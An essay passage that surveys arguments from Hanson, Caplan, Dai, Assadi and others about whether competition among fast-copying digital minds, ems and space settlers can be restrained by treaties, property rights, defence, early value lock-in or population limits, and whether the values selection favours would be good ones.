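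A limit on copying would be harder to agree on, because a rival's computers are harder to watch than a neighbour's boat. Cheating would also bring an advantage quickly. If copies double every month, a power that cheats for four months has sixteen times as many as it started with, and may by then be too strong to punish. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. For example, two countries that agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war could avoid it by dividing the disputed land accordingly, but the weaker country can't be sure that the stronger one won't use its gains to demand more.

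Assadi discusses several remedies. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. Both sides would have to trust the robots' software, which may be difficult. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. The winning program looked sound, but it could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it still had.

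Growing wealth might make agreements easier, because rich people gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose in a fight. Assadi warns that this reflects present human psychology and may not last. Selection for replication would probably undermine it by favouring lineages that always want more hardware.

Agreements work best when everyone loses by competing. If two lineages both want to make music, a race between them wastes hardware, and both would gain from a truce. But a lineage that values expansion for its own sake would gain nothing from a truce that stopped it expanding. Other powers would have to prevent anyone from creating such a lineage, or contain it while it was weak, and either would require some of the surveillance that a singleton needs.

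### Property rights and defence

Slow reproducers might not need to stop others from reproducing faster if they could keep their property. Replying to Hanson on Econlib in 2009, Caplan suggested that families who worry about falling wages should have fewer children and put the savings in a trust that buys land and capital, which become more valuable as the population grows. Their descendants would survive as a minority. This is consistent with Hanson's forecast, which he says is mostly about median income. As Dai pointed out to him, one person could have half the world's income while everyone else lived at subsistence.

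Caplan's plan works only if the family has enough children to replace itself. At 1.5 children per woman, its numbers would halve about every two generations, however much the trust was worth. The majority would also have to leave the trust alone. One of Caplan's readers doubts they would, because voters in modern democracies tend to decide that such wealth is unfair and must be shared.

Caplan raises a more violent possibility in his criticism of *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016). Ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Because ems could live through years in a single day, a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would build up quickly. Suppose an em generation lasts ten days and the risk of a war against human owners is one in a thousand per generation. Over a human generation of 28 years, which is about 1,020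 em generations, the chance of at least one war is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,020</sup> ≈ 64 per cent

This treats the risk as constant. Caplan expects it to rise as ems develop an identity and a social world of their own. The risk could instead fall, because ems would rely on the same property law to deal with each other, and seizing human wealth would make every other contract less secure.

A group that could defend itself with few resources would not have to rely on others' restraint. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the hunter-gatherers there faced no competition from farmers. Dai suggests that mutually assured destruction, in which any attacker expects to be destroyed in return, might protect small populations today. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South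 Korea's influence.

Hanson replied to Dai that strong defence might keep incomes high in nations that limited their population but would not raise the world median. This supports his forecast well, but it gives slow reproducers little reason to worry, because they would survive with their values intact. Their main problem is that nobody knows whether future weapons will favour defence. Assadi notes that if a single nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world.

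### Settling space

Space would make central control harder. An order to a colony 1,000 light years away would take at least 1,000 years to arrive, and the reply would take at least as long. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what might happen if nobody controlled the settlers. Settlers with varied values send out "seeds", ships that can found a new colony, from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. The first seed to land on an oasis keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a place nobody has reached.

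The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the edge of settlement is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

*R* is the resources available for seeds at launch, *C* is the resources each seed uses, and *A* is the number of seeds needed for one to survive the journey. If a colony waits until it has 1,000 units, each seed uses one unit and one seed in 500 survives, then *G* is 2. A colony that launches with only 500 units still founds one new colony, and it moves ahead of its neighbours. Its descendants become the new edge, and the process repeats until a lineage could not survive with any faster strategy.

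*G* is therefore 1 at the edge. Each colony grows fast and puts its resources into seeds, nearly all of which die on the way. Settlers who stayed to use an oasis for anything else would fall behind. Even those far behind the edge would be in a hurry, and Hanson's model allows for vast resources left unused in the regions they have passed.

Hanson's result assumes that settlement has gone on long enough for selection to determine behaviour at its edge. It also assumes that technology no longer improves. He defends a similar assumption in a later chapter (Hanson, 2008), arguing that we can see a million years ahead only if our descendants have by then run into limits that we can already foresee.

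The distances between stars could also protect settlers with other aims. Some writers think that distance favours defence, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Assadi credits Shulman with the argument that settlers could expand as fast as their rivals at first and pursue their own values once they were safe, as the patient music lovers do. Carrying instructions for what to do later need not slow them much. A ship slowed by one part in a trillion would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years.

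The plan could fail if speed depends on destroying the stars settlers are saving for later, or if attackers can easily capture a settled star. The philosopher Phil Torres expects settled space to be "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, who thought people without a common ruler live in fear of war. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Nobody has experience of interstellar war, so neither side can be very confident.

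### Fixing values early

A singleton that wanted to control distant colonies would have to decide the colonists' values before they left. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that universal coordination will be far harder once our descendants have spread out, and that a few choices made in our era might permanently change their options.

Human societies have trouble keeping their values because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi thinks advanced AI might change this. AI systems that made decisions and enforced the rules could store their goals exactly, correct copying errors and restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. Longer human lives would have a similar effect, because leaders could stay in office indefinitely.

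This would require engineers to build AI systems that reliably have the intended goals, but people can still test only the outward behaviour of complex ones. Someone would also have to choose the goals, and any mistake would last as long as the system did. For example, a slaveholding empire with this technology could have preserved slavery indefinitely.

### Limiting births and limiting copies

Governments have more experience controlling births than copies. From about 1980 until 2015, China limited how many children couples could have, and allowed many couples only one. Dai believes it did so to spend less on raising people and more on building machines. The government now allows three children, but there are far fewer births than when it ended the one-child limit.

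A state that wants fewer births can provide contraception, fine couples or use force, and more schooling and higher wages often reduce births too. Without a one-child rule, families in Thailand and Colombia became as small as those in much richer countries. To raise births, a state has to persuade people to take on twenty years of work they would rather avoid. Money does little to change their minds, as Singapore has found.

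With ems, unlike humans, limiting the population would be harder than increasing it. A government could add ems by buying computers and making copies, but to have fewer it would have to stop owners who profit from every copy. A copy would also be easier to hide than a child, who eventually needs a doctor and a school.

Enforcement would also have to be much faster. If a lineage multiplies by *g* in a given period, the authorities have to prevent or remove a share 1 − 1/*g* of its members in that period to keep its size constant. For the Amish, who multiply by about 2.4 in a generation, the share is 58 per cent over 28 years. For ems that double every month, it is half of all copies every month. Regulators might do better to count computers than minds, because computers come from factories and use electricity, but they would still have to know what each computer was running.

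### Are the values that win better values?

Whether it is worth trying to prevent selection for replication depends on how bad the alternative would be. Hanson doesn't give present values special status. He expects our distant descendants to resemble our hunter-gatherer ancestors, who lived near subsistence but behaved in ways that suited their world, and to see us as unusual. He imagines them writing tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long, stable ages to come and tried in vain to prevent them.

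He also thinks life near subsistence could be good. Caplan understands him to care about total rather than average welfare. On that view, a hundred times as many people with a tenth of the wellbeing each would be a tenfold improvement. Caplan adds that "subsistence" would mean only that the average person couldn't afford more than two children. Art, science and entertainment might be very cheap, and anyone who gave up having a child could afford plenty of them.

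However, selection doesn't favour happiness as such. Assadi suggests that competition might give digital workers more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Either could make them productive, and Hanson's 2009 essay gives no reason to expect joy rather than fear. If total welfare is what matters, a huge population of frightened minds would be a great loss.

Hanson is right that our values are partly an accident of evolution and culture, but so are any values that would replace them. If this counts against our values, it counts equally against the ones that selection favours. People choosing between possible futures can only judge them by their own values.

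Bostrom worries that the winners might lack consciousness as well as our opinions. Assadi reports his extreme case, in which digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete, much as whales lost their feet. A reader of Dai's list mentions the "uninhabited society" in Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, whose workers the reader would not count as people. Such an economy could keep growing and inventing things with nobody there to enjoy them.

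The best reason to think selection would preserve consciousness is that consciousness may come with abilities that competition rewards, such as planning and keeping track of one's own thoughts. If every mind capable of building a spaceship has experiences, selection can't remove the experiences and keep the ability. No one understands consciousness well enough to say whether this is true. Even if it is, we could lose other things we value, because competition rewards cooperation among equals but may not reward kindness to those who can offer nothing in return.

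Assadi argues that fitness and moral worth are different properties, and that it would be strange if they always coincided. Farming, for example, spread even though it made people less healthy. A defender of selection can reply that selection also gave us love of children, friendship and curiosity. This shows that good traits can be fit in some conditions, but ems would live in very different ones, and Hanson himself expects the wish to raise children to weaken among them.

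A better reply is that values have no effect if nobody holds them. Anyone who wants the future to contain music has to care whether music lovers survive, even if survival doesn't improve their taste. This is a reason to help good values compete, by teaching patience or protecting property, but not to approve of whichever values win.

Methods of prevention also differ in how much control they require. Enforcing a cap on everyone's births or copies would take an authority powerful enough to do great harm for a very long time. Assadi warns that trying to stop an evolutionary future might be hopeless or might increase other risks. A ban on creating minds that want only to expand would restrict far fewer people, although inspectors would still need a way to tell what a mind wants.
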